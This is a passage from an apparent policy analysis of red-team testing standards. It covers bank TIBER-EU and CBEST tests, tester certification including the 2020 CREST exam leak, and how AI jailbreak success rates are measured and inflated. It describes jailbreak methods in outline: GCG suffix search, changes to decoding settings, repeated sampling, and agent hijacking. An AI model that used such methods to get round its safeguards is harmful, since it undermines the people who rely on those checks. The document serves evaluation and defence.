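If a member of the blue team identifies the testers beyond doubt, the control team proposes a way to continue in secret, which the test manager has to validate. As a last resort, the testers can continue that scenario in the open, working with the defenders. The open testing still counts towards the 12-week minimum, so a test of minimum length may not be secret throughout. The final summary has to disclose any open testing.

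When the attack ends, the control team tells the blue team about the test. The testers have four weeks to write their report. The blue team has ten weeks from the end of the attack to write its own, listing what it detected at each step with log entries as evidence. Comparing the two reports shows whether the blue team missed the helpdesk call or noticed something odd and closed the alert.

The two sides then replay the attack step by step and discuss what the testers could have done with more time. Next comes purple teaming, where attackers and defenders work through the test together and consider moves the testers didn't make. Heron might ask what would have happened if the helpdesk had refused to give out the password. Both exercises must take place within ten weeks of the end of the attack.

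Once the test manager has assessed the reports, Heron has eight weeks to write a summary and a remediation plan that lists the weaknesses, their causes, the repairs and the people responsible for them. The parties also give feedback on each other. Finally, the authority issues an attestation that the test followed the rules.

If Heron used all the time available at every stage and its testers attacked for the minimum 12 weeks, the whole test would take about 14 or 15 months, plus the test manager's assessment. The attack would take about a fifth of that.

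### Leg-ups

Real attackers can prepare for months and break the law. Heron's testers have a limited number of weeks, and their contract should forbid bribery, threats and blackmail. To compensate, the control team can give them a leg-up, meaning access or information they haven't obtained themselves. The Bank of England calls this "de-chaining" the attack, because the testers can skip a link in the chain.

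The test plan lists the leg-ups the testers expect to need and sets deadlines for them. If the testers are still outside Heron's network at the deadline, the control team might give them an ordinary employee's account, which a real criminal could have bought from a dishonest clerk. Any further leg-up needs the approval of both the control team and the test manager. The ECB doesn't want banks to hand over a flag or switch off security controls. It also expects any information they provide to be something an advanced attacker could have found with more time and fewer ethical limits than the testers have.

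A leg-up changes the meaning of a successful attack. Suppose that the testers must get into the network before they can reach the payment system. Then:

chance of reaching payments = chance of getting in × chance of reaching payments once in

With an employee's account, the testers can study the second factor without breaking in first. Suppose a real gang would get into Heron one time in five and, once inside, would reach the payment system nine times in ten. Its overall chance would be 18%. Testers with a leg-up would probably reach the payment system, and a careless reader of their report might conclude that Heron was almost defenceless. A single test can't estimate either factor well, since the testers usually try each stage only a few times.

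Without the leg-up, the report would describe 12 weeks of failed phishing and miss the flaws that matter most once an attacker gets in. The Bank of England also values malicious-insider scenarios because they test controls inside the network, where defences may be thinner. Leg-ups therefore help testers find flaws but make measurement harder. TIBER reports must at least list every leg-up, so readers can tell which parts of the attack the testers achieved on their own.

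### Which rules are fixed

TIBER-EU's rules map fairly neatly onto the six elements of a red-team exercise that a standard could fix.

| Element | What TIBER-EU fixes | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Process | Phases, roles, documents, approvals, deadlines, secrecy from the blue team, at least 12 weeks of active testing | The order of the scenarios, and any time beyond 12 weeks |
| Scope and threat model | A focus on critical functions, flags for the systems in scope, at least three scenarios covering availability, integrity and confidentiality | Which attackers to imitate, and whether to include a scenario-X |
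| Testers | An outside intelligence company, and minimum requirements for both companies | Which companies the bank hires |
| Attacks | Legal and ethical limits, and approval of the plan and any changes | The route and the techniques within those limits |
| Scoring | No pass mark or overall grade | How the parties judge the importance of each weakness |
| Reporting | The minimum contents of each report and of the attestation | The findings themselves |

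The best part of the design is its rule on scenarios, which sets how a bank arrives at a threat model without prescribing the model itself. Every bank has to consider an attack on availability, but the attacker could be a ransomware gang at one bank and a hostile government at another.

This method is also biased toward known kinds of attack, because the ECB wants scenarios to reflect what is realistic, not everything that is theoretically possible, and the evidence for what is realistic consists mostly of past attacks. The ECB tries to limit the problem by asking testers to combine the methods of several attackers instead of copying an old case. Still, in a test with three scenarios, at least two have to rest on intelligence about known threats, which leaves at most one for an attacker that intelligence providers haven't noticed.

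CBEST fixes less than TIBER-EU in some respects and more in others. Its minimum criteria set no number of weeks and require only that the length suit the scope. But the UK regulator identifies the business services to test, whereas in TIBER-EU the bank proposes the functions and the authority validates them. The Bank of England also wants every CBEST to consider malicious insiders and attacks through suppliers, although the parties can decide not to test them. Physical break-ins may fall outside a CBEST, while TIBER-EU allows them if the bank consents and the testers stay within the law.

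### Why nobody passes or fails

Neither scheme gives the bank a pass or a fail. The ECB describes a TIBER test as a learning experience and a snapshot, not a comprehensive assessment.

A fair score would be hard to devise anyway. Suppose Heron loses three flags to testers who imitate a state-backed group and receive two leg-ups, while another bank loses one flag to testers who imitate a criminal gang and receive none. Nobody can tell from these results which bank is safer, because the attackers had different skills, the flags differed in difficulty, and the testers followed different routes. By leaving the attack free, the central banks gave up a common scale for comparing banks.

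A pass mark would also give banks a stronger reason to cheat. The Bank of England already asks testing companies to report banks that leave vulnerable systems out of the scope, warn their security staff, alter the final reports or press testers for a good result. Even without a pass mark, a bad result has consequences, because regulators use CBEST to form a view of a bank's security and follow the repairs for six to 12 months or longer. The ECB goes further in separating learning from supervision. It strongly encourages authorities not to let the people who run a TIBER test supervise the same bank during it.

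A bank can fail to hold a proper test. The TIBER test manager can invalidate a test if somebody compromises its secrecy, there is foul play, or the testers or the intelligence company don't do their job. The bank may continue the test for its own benefit, but the authority won't issue an attestation.

The attestation must include the dates of the test, the functions in scope, any of those functions that the testers didn't test, the length of the attack in days and whether the bank used its own staff as testers. It doesn't have to include the number of flags the testers captured. A foreign authority can tell from the attestation that Heron took a proper test, but would need the confidential summary to find out how Heron did. Anybody who has neither document, such as a customer choosing between two banks, learns nothing about which one is safer.

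### What the CBEST findings show

The best published evidence on whether this works comes from the regulators' own summaries. The Bank of England's *2025 CBEST Thematic* covers 13 assessments from 2025. The testers exploited weak passwords, passwords that staff had stored in spreadsheets or open file shares, and systems that banks hadn't patched or configured securely. Some banks gave too many people powerful access, or failed to separate their critical systems from the rest of the network. Others had badly tuned alarms that missed the early stages of the attack. Some helpdesks did little or nothing to check who was calling.

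The report also counts 469 successful tactics across the 13 assessments, or about 36 each, but this total is hard to interpret. The Bank of England sorted the attackers' moves using MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue in which a tactic is an attacker's aim at one stage, such as moving between computers or gaining more privileges. The catalogue has far fewer than 469 tactics, so the total must count the same ones many times. The report doesn't count failed attempts, so it gives no success rate. The total also combines moves that followed a leg-up with moves the testers managed unaided.

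Still, the figure does show that the tests aren't a formality. Regulators considered these firms important enough to select, and testers repeatedly got past their defences in live systems. The firms also scored the maturity of their own threat-intelligence work, and beat their targets in every area. The two results don't contradict each other, because threat intelligence is a different skill from keeping attackers out. But a regulator learns more from hearing that a tester persuaded the helpdesk to give out a password than from a self-assessment in which firms beat their targets.

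The findings are also rather basic, and they don't seem to be new. The Bank of England had already said in its 2024 guide that earlier CBEST findings highlighted the importance of strong cyber hygiene. This doesn't show that the tests fail to make banks safer, because the 13 firms of 2025 may not be the ones that regulators tested before, and a weakness that persists across the sector may have disappeared at the banks that took a test. The Bank of England does warn, however, that quick fixes often leave the underlying cause in place, so the same kind of weakness returns.

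A simulated attack shows which of a thousand small faults lead to the payment system, and the blue team's report shows whether anybody noticed. An automatic scanner can't show either, and it can't ring the helpdesk. But it can list unpatched servers at a fraction of the cost, so a year-long project may not be needed just to find weak passwords.

But this is only evidence for attacking the whole bank, not yet for leaving the attack open. If phishing, reused passwords and a chat with the helpdesk are enough to get in, a fixed script containing those moves might have found much the same weaknesses. The freedom to improvise should matter most at a well-defended bank, where the obvious moves fail. The published findings combine all 13 firms, so they don't show what worked at the well-defended ones.

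To settle this, regulators would need to compare a CBEST test with an unscripted test of the same bank, and the thematic report contains no such comparison. Ideally, two equally skilled teams would attack the same bank, with the same flags and the same amount of time. One would follow the full procedure, and the other would have only legal limits and an emergency telephone number. CAISI could cleanly compare old and new attacks on an AI agent because it could run the agent as often as it liked. But a bank has only one live payment system, and the first team's attack might alert the defenders to the second.

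The authorities may already have part of the answer. The testers' report on a TIBER test must describe any deviations from the plan, the routes that succeeded and failed, and the flags they reached. If testers often leave the plan and find serious weaknesses when they do, their freedom is real and useful, but if they rarely leave it, the line about the playbook means much less in practice. The ECB already encourages national authorities to pool anonymised findings, so the authorities could count the deviations without naming any bank.

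The tests are also far apart. If a bank takes a 12-week test every three years, testers are attacking it about 8% of the time. During the other 92%, it installs new software, hires new staff and changes suppliers, and real attackers can strike at any point. The ECB acknowledges this by calling the test a "snapshot". Longer or freer attacks wouldn't help much, because the problem is how seldom they happen. Routine scans and other fixed checks can run every week, and they would catch many of the faults that the thematic report describes.

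The Bank of England has also noticed that testers can become predictable. It strongly encourages banks to use a different testing company for each CBEST, and says regulators will look more closely at those that don't. Because a new company brings different methods, this is a sensible way to keep the attack varied without writing anything about the attack into the standard.

### What it costs to approve every change

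Under TIBER-EU, the control team and the test manager must approve any change to the test plan after they have signed it off. This fits awkwardly with the instruction to be creative, because a real attacker can try a new idea without anyone's approval.

The plan can solve part of the problem. The ECB asks testers to include several options for each phase in case the first fails. If the plan listed both phishing and the helpdesk, Heron's testers could presumably switch from one to the other without approval. They would still need approval for anything nobody thought of when writing the plan, and those are the moves a bank hires a red team for.

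CBEST is looser here. The bank's control group accepts the plan, and the regulator comments on a draft but doesn't have to approve the final version. During the attack, the testers discuss scenario changes with the control group and the regulator as needed, though the regulator still has to agree to any leg-up.

The approvals exist because the testers work on live systems. A mistake could stop Heron's payments, and those of the smaller banks that depend on it, or expose customers' data. The control team can halt the test at any time if it fears damage. Real attackers are dangerous partly because they don't care what they break, and no regulator could let testers imitate that. For some destructive attacks, CBEST lets testers reach the point where they could do the damage and makes them stop there. The Bank of England accepts that this has less impact than a full test.

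Waiting for approval probably does little harm to a test when the testers are imitating a patient attacker. A state-backed group that wants to stay hidden for a year may make only a few moves in a month, so a weekly meeting wouldn't slow the testers down much. Waiting does much more harm when they are imitating a gang that goes from a stolen password to locked servers in an afternoon. If Heron's testers obtain a password at ten in the morning and its owner is likely to report the problem by lunchtime, a decision the next day is useless. Daily contact helps, as does the requirement that the control team prepare leg-ups in advance, but neither is as fast as going ahead without approval.

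The approvals may also affect what the testers suggest. The control team consists of Heron's own staff, who would have to explain an outage to the board and might also be reluctant to explain an embarrassing break-in. Testers who expect the team to refuse an idea may not propose it. The test manager, who works for the authority, can take a disagreement to more senior people, but this is only a partial safeguard because it doesn't cover ideas the testers never propose.

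Authorities could preserve more realism by approving limits instead of individual moves. The test plan already has to state which techniques the testers may and may not use. Testers could be allowed to do anything within those limits without asking again, and need the two signatures only for steps that might interrupt a service or damage data. The testers' report has to list the leg-ups that Heron granted and the deviations from the plan, but it doesn't have to include requests that Heron or the authority refused. If testers also had to record every idea that an approval blocked or delayed, the authorities would know after a few dozen tests how much realism they were giving up.

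## The case for certifying the testers instead of the test

Under CBEST and TIBER-EU, the testers choose their route of attack, so the value of a test depends heavily on who they are. Suppose two banks each receive a report stating that testers attacked for 12 weeks and never reached the payment system. One bank's team may have tried forty ideas, while the other's sent the same phishing email every week. A regulator in another country who did not attend the weekly meetings would struggle to tell from the reports which test was more thorough.

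If outsiders can't judge an open-ended test by its result, a certifying body can at least check beforehand that the testers are able to find difficult weaknesses, have no reason to hide them, and would lose something by doing bad work. Medical boards license surgeons on much the same reasoning. A board examines surgeons and can revoke their licenses, but it doesn't script their operations, because patients differ. Of the six elements of a red-team exercise, this approach standardizes only the testers.

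### How penetration testers earn their certificates

CREST, a British non-profit body, accredits security firms and examines individual testers. To accredit a firm, it reviews the firm's services, security practices, staff competence and governance, according to Journal of Cyber Policy's *CREST introduces a staged pathway for advancement to globally-recognised CREST cybersecurity accreditation*. Individual testers take exams at several levels. The exam for registered testers, one of the lower levels, covers basic vulnerability assessment and finding known security bugs, according to Computing's *NCC Group's internal training data*. There are higher-level certificates for experienced testers of infrastructure and of web applications. Certificates last three years, after which holders have to requalify.

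CBEST checks both companies and individuals. The Bank of England accepts only intelligence and testing companies with CBEST accreditation, which CREST administers. The bank's main contacts at these companies include a CREST Certified Threat Intelligence Manager and a CREST Certified Simulated Attack Manager. The exams for these two certifications focus more on running an operation than on breaking into computers, which seems right for people who may have to decide at short notice whether an attack is about to damage a bank's live systems.

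CREST also tries to hold its members accountable for their work. Its *Code of Conduct* (2025) sets requirements on competence, clients' interests, ethics and sanctions, and CREST backs the code with a complaints process for clients.

The UK government has a separate scheme, called CHECK, for testing its own systems and other critical ones. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cybersecurity agency, approves the firms, and a qualified team leader has to run each test. Testers also need security clearance, because the government has to trust their discretion as well as their skill. For years, passing a CREST examination was one route to CHECK status, and testers had to renew the qualification every three years. The NCSC has since been moving towards professional titles from the UK Cyber Security Council, whose assessments also cover a candidate's experience and ethics.

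The best-known practical examination leads to the OffSec Certified Professional (OSCP) certification from OffSec, a training company. Candidates have just under 24 hours to break into several unfamiliar machines, then another 24 to write a report explaining how they did it. The OSCP never expires, but since late 2024 OffSec has also awarded an OSCP+, which expires after three years unless the holder renews it.

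A hands-on exam comes much closer to real work than a multiple-choice one. But the candidate knows there is a way in, because the examiners planted the weaknesses. A tester at a bank doesn't know whether the server she is attacking has a flaw, and much of her skill lies in deciding when to give up on it and try to trick the helpdesk instead.

### The EU's rules for testers

EU law puts more weight on experience than on examinations. DORA lets testers either hold a certificate from an accreditation body in a member state or follow a formal code of conduct or ethical framework, so the certificate is optional. The European Commission's 2025 regulation on these tests adds minimum requirements for the outside companies a bank hires:

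| | Testing company | Threat-intelligence company |
|---|---|---|
| References from earlier assignments | At least five | At least three |
| Manager's experience | At least five years | At least five years |
| Other staff | At least two people with two years each | At least one person with two years |
| The team's combined earlier assignments | At least five | At least three |

Both companies must hand over CVs and copies of certificates, though the regulation names no particular certificate. Both need insurance that covers misconduct and negligence. If one company supplies both the intelligence and the attack, it must keep the two teams separate. The bank checks all this and sends the evidence to the authority, which can stop the bank from signing the contract. In exceptional circumstances, a bank may hire a company that falls short of the requirements if the bank takes steps to reduce the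 extra risk and records them.

Years of experience and references are easy to check, which is probably why the Commission chose them, but they are weaker evidence of skill. Clients write the references, and a client usually doesn't know when its testers have missed something.

The regulation also limits banks' use of their own staff as testers. The authority must approve their use, and the in-house team needs a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group's IT company for the previous 12 months. The 12-month requirement presumably stops a bank from putting a contractor on the payroll just for the test. A bank that uses in-house testers must use outside testers for every third test, and a mixed team counts as in-house. DORA bars the large banks that the ECB supervises directly from using in-house testers.

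In-house testers already know the network, which could save weeks, but they also share many of its builders' assumptions and may have to criticise a colleague's work. At the usual pace of one test every three years, the rule allows a bank to go nine years between tests by outsiders. That seems a long time, given that the Bank of England wants a different testing company for every CBEST test.

### The 2020 examination leak

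Certification works only if a pass is evidence of skill. In August 2020, documents bearing the name of NCC Group, a large British security firm and CREST member, appeared on GitHub and Dropbox. Some gave step-by-step advice on passing CREST's examinations. Somebody had also posted multiple-choice questions with the answers.

CREST appointed an independent investigator, and the NCSC carried out its own inquiry. The process took about a year. The investigator interviewed 22 people in confidence and identified 25 files of concern out of about 400, according to Muncaster (2021), in *CREST Concludes Investigation and Responds to NCC Group Exam Leak Scandal*. The 25 included "brain dumps", which are notes candidates write from memory after an exam.

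CREST concluded that on two occasions between 2012 and 2014, NCC Group employees and candidates had broken its code of conduct and their non-disclosure agreements, and it held the firm "vicariously responsible" as their employer. It found no evidence that NCC Group knew about or approved of the breaches, or that any candidate had gained an unfair advantage. NCC Group (2021) accepted the requirements CREST imposed, and CREST did not expel it. Nobody established who had posted the files, according to PortSwigger's *Security consulting firm insists no student gained an unfair advantage* (2021).

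The inquiry did not find that unqualified people had cheated their way into the profession, but it couldn't easily have ruled this out. CREST pointed to the lack of anomalies in the evidence about NCC Group's candidates. However, a candidate who used the notes and narrowly passed would look like anyone else who narrowly passed.

The affair was worse for accountability. Vumetric's *We'd love to report on the outcome of the CREST exam cheatsheet* (2021) recounts that CREST kept the investigator's full report confidential because it contained information given in confidence. The panel that reviewed the report and recommended what to do came from CREST's executive, whose members the accredited firms elect. CREST's British chair, a director at NCC Group, stood aside. Ian Glover, then CREST's president, replied to suspicions of favouritism that every member pays the same fee, so a big firm has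 no financial hold over CREST. That is a fair answer about money, but a group of firms was still judging one of its own, on evidence that buyers of penetration tests couldn't read. The Pwnie Awards, the security community's mock prizes, nominated CREST and NCC Group for ["Most Epic Fail"](Pwnie Awards' *The 2021 Pwnie Nominee For Most Epic Fail* (2021)).

An examination is also a fixed test, and candidates can prepare for it. Training firms learn what comes up and teach it, with or without stolen notes, just as a vendor builds a filter around known attacks. Certification therefore moves the problem of keeping a test fresh from every bank to one examination board. This helps because a board can rewrite one examination more easily than a regulator can keep rewriting an attack list for a whole sector. CREST considered the leaked material out of date by 2020 but still updated the examinations.

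### Payment-card tests

A skilled tester can still do poor work if that is what the client wants to buy. Companies that handle card payments have to follow the Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard, which requires a penetration test of the systems around card data at least once a year and after any significant change. The tester must be qualified and independent of the people who run those systems, but may be an employee and needs no particular certificate.

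Suppose a retailer gets two quotes from firms whose testers hold the same certificates, one for three days at £4,000 and one for 15 days at £20,000. If both tests cover the required systems, the retailer can show either report to its assessor. It also has to fix any exploitable weakness the testers find and pay for a retest, so a thorough test costs more in both fees and repairs. A retailer that cares only about passing its assessment will choose the three-day test, and firms that want its business will learn to offer short tests.

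CREST can examine whether a tester is able to find a subtle flaw, but it can't make her client pay her to look for one. TIBER-EU addresses this by requiring the attack to last at least 12 weeks and the authority to approve the bank's scope. Certified testers seem to need similar protection, because clients have the same incentive to buy a shallow test however good the tester is.

### How far certified testers differ

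A certificate sets a minimum standard for testers. If regulators treat certified testers as interchangeable, differences in how much they would find on the same target matter a good deal.

This could be measured by having two accredited firms attack copies of one network without seeing each other's work. Their overlap also gives a rough estimate of what both missed, by a method that biologists use to count fish:

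estimated weaknesses in total = (found by A × found by B) ÷ found by both

If firm A finds 12 weaknesses, firm B finds 10, and they have four in common, the estimated total is 30. Together they found 18, and either firm alone would have missed more than half of the 30. If they had eight in common instead, the estimate would be 15, and the bank could reasonably trust either firm.

The formula assumes that the firms search independently and that every weakness is equally easy to find, but neither is true in practice. Testers who studied for the same exam tend to look in the same places, which raises the overlap and makes the estimate too low. A common syllabus could therefore make testers' findings more alike while they all miss the same weaknesses.

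Examination boards already hold marking records that should show how widely the people who pass differ in what they find, because many candidates attack the same practice network. A board could publish those figures without naming anyone. The contest that Nasr and colleagues ran weakly suggests that people who attack AI models also differ in what they find, but only three people attempted every scenario, and they were contestants, not accredited testers.

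### Credentials for attacking AI

Several bodies have begun to offer credentials for testing AI, most of them in 2026. In August, CREST opened an accreditation called Security Testing of AI for firms that test systems built on generative AI. Compare the Cloud's *Testing the testers* reports that CREST assesses a firm's technical expertise, methods, quality controls, tools, evaluation of AI-specific risks, and the standard of evidence behind its conclusions. The accreditation covers the whole system around a model, including its data sources, memory and connected tools. A separate CREST accreditation from July is for firms that use AI in ordinary penetration tests. Ten firms were the first to receive it, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *CREST Onboards First Cohort for AI-Enabled Pentesting Accreditation* (2026).

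In May 2026 Singapore's government announced a similar programme to accredit companies that jailbreak and test AI products for clients, due to start by the third quarter of the year. The AI Verify Foundation, a non-profit subsidiary of a government agency, is in charge of it (EDB, *New Singapore scheme to certify firms that test and jailbreak AI systems*, 2026).

OffSec launched an AI red-teaming course and certificate for individuals, the OSAI, on 31 March 2026. The exam follows the format of the OSCP, with 24 hours to attack and another 24 to submit a report, which OffSec grades for correctness and completeness. OffSec advertises attacks on language models, on systems of several AI agents, and on the databases from which models retrieve documents. But its template for the exam report mostly has spaces for the computers a candidate has taken over, in two chains that each end at a domain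 controller, the server that manages accounts on a Windows network. A good part of the exam therefore seems to be a conventional break-in that passes through AI systems.

Other training companies sell certificates too. Learn Prompting's *AI Red Teaming* offers one called AIRTA+, and its sales page mentions six-figure salaries and a money-back guarantee. The EC-Council, an established certification company, has one called COASP. Companies that sell both the course and the certificate have an interest in making the certificate look valuable, and buyers have little to check it against. After the CREST leak, the SANS Institute, itself a training and certification body, suggested that reputable outside boards should accredit certifiers and audit them often, but the new AI certifiers are not obliged to accept this.

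CREST requires applicants for its AI accreditation to hold its penetration-testing accreditation or apply for both together. This makes sense for testing an email assistant, where the damage comes through tools and data. It fits less well for testing whether a determined user could talk a model into explaining how to make a nerve agent. The best people for that job might be a chemist and someone good at inventing stories, neither of whom has ever tested a network.

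### California's register of AI auditors

California has taken a different approach that requires no examination. AB 1405, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 9 September 2026, requires the state to set up a public register of AI auditors by 1 January 2029. After that date, only registered auditors may sell or carry out a "covered AI audit". The governor has since ordered officials to bring some deadlines forward by about a year, according to Mondaq's *California Establishes First-in-the-Nation Framework For Verifying Independent AI Auditors* (2026).

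Under the law's text (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026), an auditor registers by submitting contact details, a list of any certificates, a description of its services in at most 500 words, and its operating procedure. The procedure must name the standards the auditor applies and the basis for any claims about its accuracy. The state doesn't test the quality of any of this, and the register must carry a notice that a listing is not an endorsement. The law requires each audit team to have the necessary skills collectively, but it leaves the auditor to judge whether the team does.

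Most of the law concerns independence and accountability. An auditor may not review its own work or have a financial interest that would impair its judgement. It may not assign anyone who, in the previous 12 months, held material responsibility at the audited company for the subject of the audit. Auditors must describe the limits of each audit, including gaps in their access, and keep their records for ten years. Members of the public can report misconduct, and the state can remove an auditor from its register after giving it a chance to fix the problem or contest the decision.

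Legislators weakened one rule before passing the law. An earlier version barred auditors from taking a job with the audited company for 12 months after the audit. The final law bars them from seeking or accepting one only while they are working on the audit, so they can start negotiating as soon as it ends.

AB 1405 also covers less than the phrase "AI auditor" suggests, because it applies only to audits of the controls a company needs to comply with state law. A red team hired only to inform the developer would probably not need to register, and no developer has to commission an audit to do business in the state.

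### Whether an examination can keep up

Certificates last for years, even though methods for attacking AI models change within months. Someone who passed OffSec's exam in April 2026 holds the OSAI certification for life, while the OSAI+ awarded with it expires after three years unless the holder completes continuing education.

In CAISI's hijacking exercise, the attacks that the team wrote for a new model worked far more often than the strongest known attack. A tester certified only on knowledge of existing attacks would have made the model look much safer than it was.

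The skills that produced the new attacks probably stay useful longer than any single attack. A tester who can study an unfamiliar defence, guess why it works and revise a failed attempt should still be able to do so two years later. An examination can test for this only if the defence is new to the candidate, so the board would have to replace its targets every few months, which would also make leaked notes much less useful.

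Automated attack programs could help set the pass mark, since people in Nasr and colleagues' contest solved scenarios that the program couldn't. An examiner could run the best available program on every new scenario, discard the ones it solves, and mark candidates only on the rest. A pass would then show that the candidate can do something that software can't, and the standard would rise as the software improved. But writing enough scenarios would be expensive. If they resembled the contest's, examiners would discard about two of every three, and that share would presumably grow.

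## The case that results mean little unless they can be compared

A hospital is choosing between two chatbots for its patients. One vendor reports that attackers got past its safeguards in 2% of attempts, and the other reports 9%. Both hired accredited testers. The hospital still can't tell which chatbot is safer, because the first vendor's testers may have tried each old jailbreak once while the second's spent a month inventing new ones. Accreditation certifies the testers' ability, but it doesn't make their results comparable.

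Buyers and regulators have the most to gain from standard measurement. Their main complaint is that, without a standard, a developer can choose the attacks, the judge and the number it publishes, and can look at the results before choosing. Dheekonda, Pearce and Landers (2026), in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era*, present a tool from their company, Dreadnode, with more than 45 attacks, 450 ways of transforming a prompt and 130 scoring methods. Picking one of each gives over 2.6 million combinations. They report an attack success rate of about 85% against Meta's Llama Scout. Some other combination would presumably give a far lower rate against the same model, and a developer that wanted a low number could publish that one without lying.

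### Security theater

Feffer and colleagues asked in the subtitle of their 2024 survey whether red-teaming was a "silver bullet or security theater", the latter meaning precautions that reassure people without making them much safer. All six exercises they examined found problematic behaviour, and none ended with a decision to hold the model back. The developers often gave few details of their repairs, so outsiders could rarely tell whether the repairs had worked. Feffer and colleagues feared that red-teaming could shrink to "approval-stamping", where a developer announces only that it held an exercise.

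Readers couldn't have compared the six exercises either. Crowdworkers spent about 30 to 50 minutes on a task, while two developers mentioned testing for six or seven months before release. Some experts got versions of a model without its guardrails. No developer published the full cost, so readers couldn't weigh the findings against the effort behind them.

Feffer and colleagues still saw some value in red-teaming. In every exercise, the testers found harmful behaviour that more systematic methods seemed to have missed. The researchers recommended that each report state the resources used, whether the exercise met goals set beforehand, what the developer did about the findings, and what other evaluations it ran. From such a report, the hospital might learn that the 2% came from a single afternoon's work, but it still wouldn't know what a month's work would have produced.

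Two shared test suites appeared in the same year and went further, so that different laboratories could at least run the same test. HarmBench, by Mantas Mazeika and colleagues, put automated attacks and models into one framework, with trained classifiers as judges. For JailbreakBench, Patrick Chao and colleagues fixed a list of harmful behaviours, specified the attacker's access, supplied a common judge and asked researchers to publish their attacks.

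### What a success rate estimates

Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues at Microsoft argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* (2026) that researchers often draw conclusions that attack success rates don't support, even when everyone has used the same setup. They borrow their method from the social sciences, where researchers have long had to measure things that have no obvious unit, such as democracy.

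The argument starts with a medical trial. Suppose 65% of patients on a new drug are alive after three years, against 40% on the usual treatment. Nobody disputes those numbers, but a doctor who calls the new drug better is talking about future patients, and the trial only estimates how they will do. If the researchers had compared two-year survival on the new drug with three-year survival on the old one, the results wouldn't show which drug was better, however many patients they recruited.

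An attack success rate is an estimate too. What it estimates is the chance that an attack succeeds across a whole population of attacks, of which the testers tried a few. Chouldechova and colleagues want testers to say which population they mean by writing down a probabilistic threat model. It consists of:

1. A success criterion, s, which settles whether a reply really counts as harmful. This is an ideal ruling, like the one an expert would give after reading the company's policy carefully.
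2. A goal distribution, 𝒟, which describes what attackers ask for and how often.
3. Conditions, 𝒞, which cover the attacker's access, resources, information and anything else that governs the attempt.

For a system L that receives a single attempt at each request P, the quantity of interest is then

α = probability that s(L(P); P) = 1, for P drawn from 𝒟 under conditions 𝒞

Testers can't observe s or 𝒟 directly, so they use a judge in place of s and a list of prompts in place of 𝒟. The rate they publish is their estimate of α.

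Two attack success rates are safe to compare if they meet two conditions. The first is conceptual coherence, which means that the quantities they are meant to measure are worth comparing. Two-year and three-year survival, for example, fail this condition. The second is measurement validity, which means that each rate measures the quantity it is meant to. Chouldechova and colleagues worry more about bias than about small samples, the usual concern of statisticians, because sending more prompts doesn't reduce bias.

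### How one attack can score 1% and 63%

The plainest way to lose conceptual coherence is to count tries differently. If an attack has chance p of working on each try, and the tries are independent, then

chance of at least one success in K tries = 1 − (1 − p)^K

Suppose an attack on the hospital's chatbot works 1% of the time. Over 100 tries, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.99^100, or about 63%. The vendor can truthfully report a 1% success rate per try, while a competitor truthfully reports a 63% success rate per 100 tries for the same attack on the same chatbot.

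Yangsibo Huang and colleagues made this mistake in a 2023 paper introducing a jailbreak that changes the settings controlling how a model picks its next word. They compared it with GCG, an established method that searches for a string of characters to add to the prompt. Against one version of Meta's Llama 2, they reported success rates of 89% for their method and 31% for GCG. But GCG got one reply per request, while their method got 392, eight under each of 49 settings, and a scoring program picked the most promising one for the judge. An attack that works 1% of the time would succeed at least once in 392 tries about 98% of the time, so the 89% shows very little about whether the new method is better.

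Chouldechova and colleagues reran the experiment with 49 replies to each request at every setting. A single reply succeeded about 20% of the time at most settings, but the chance of at least one success in 49 rose steeply with temperature, which controls how random the model's word choice is. Most of the gain that Huang and colleagues credited to the settings therefore seems to have come from repeated tries. The settings may still matter somewhat, since the single-try success rate rose with temperature on a smaller version of the model.

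A buyer usually can't use the formula to convert one kind of rate into the other, because it assumes that every request has the same chance of success. For example, 100 harmful requests might succeed 1% of the time on average. If each has a 1% chance, about 63 of them will succeed at least once in 100 tries each. If one always works and the other 99 never do, the average is still 1%, but only that one will succeed in 100 tries each.

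CAISI's repeated hijacking attempts show the same unevenness. If every task had the 57% success rate that CAISI measured for a single try, 25 independent tries would almost certainly have broken all of them, but the average success rate reached only 80%. Either some tasks were much harder than others or the tries weren't independent. To make rates comparable, a test standard would therefore have to require reports of the number of tries and the results for each request.

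Repeating a plain request can rival a clever jailbreak. A large study by Junjie Chu and colleagues gave each of 17 jailbreaks about 50 tries but sent the plain requests only once. Chouldechova and colleagues sent each plain request 50 times to one of the safer models in that study, at a high temperature, and got at least one successful reply for 83% of the requests. The best jailbreak had scored 88%, and many had scored below 60%. The two teams used different judges, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but anyone who promotes a clever jailbreak (or a defence against one) should probably have to show that it beats asking the same question 50 times.

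### Harmless requests and mistaken judges

Sometimes the measurements are bad even though the quantities are comparable. Chu's team wrote 160 requests that were supposed to break the usage policies of big AI companies. One is for tips on using adult dating apps. Answering it doesn't violate any sensible reading of those policies, yet the team counts an answer as a successful attack.

Chu's team reported success rates above 80% for two OpenAI models on requests about political activities, and contrasted them with the company's explicit ban on such activities. Those rates mostly reflect the choice of questions. Chouldechova and colleagues reviewed the ten requests in this category and found one where a helpful answer would clearly break OpenAI's policy, seven borderline cases and two that were clearly fine. Many only asked whether the model was able to do something, such as write campaign scripts.

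Comparisons between kinds of harm have the same problem. If the fraud requests are subtle and the hate speech requests are blatant, a model will look weaker on fraud whatever its real weaknesses are. The comparison would make sense if testers sampled requests in proportion to what users actually type, because the rates would then describe the system in ordinary use.

Then there is the judge. It can miss harmful replies and it can flag harmless ones. Call the share of harmful replies that it catches TPR (true positive rate) and the share of harmless replies that it flags FPR (false positive rate). On average, the published rate will be

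expected attack success rate = TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)

Chouldechova and colleagues give an example of two systems that each produce harmful replies 50% of the time, and a judge that is right 80% of the time on each. On the first system, the judge catches 76% of harmful replies and flags 16% of harmless ones, so the published rate is 46%. On the second, it catches 90% and flags 30%, so the published rate is 60%. The buyer sees a 14-point gap between two equally safe systems, even though the same judge scored both with equal accuracy.

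A judge's errors can differ between systems for mundane reasons. HarmBench reports that success rates fell as models wrote longer replies, and fixes the length in response. Chouldechova and colleagues suspect that the judge's errors caused the drop, since it's hard to see how extra words at the end would make a harmful reply harmless. In a study by Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues, a rule-based judge put the attack success rate at 24% for Anthropic's Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. When ChatGPT judged the attacks, the rates were 64% and 36%, which reversed which model looked safer.

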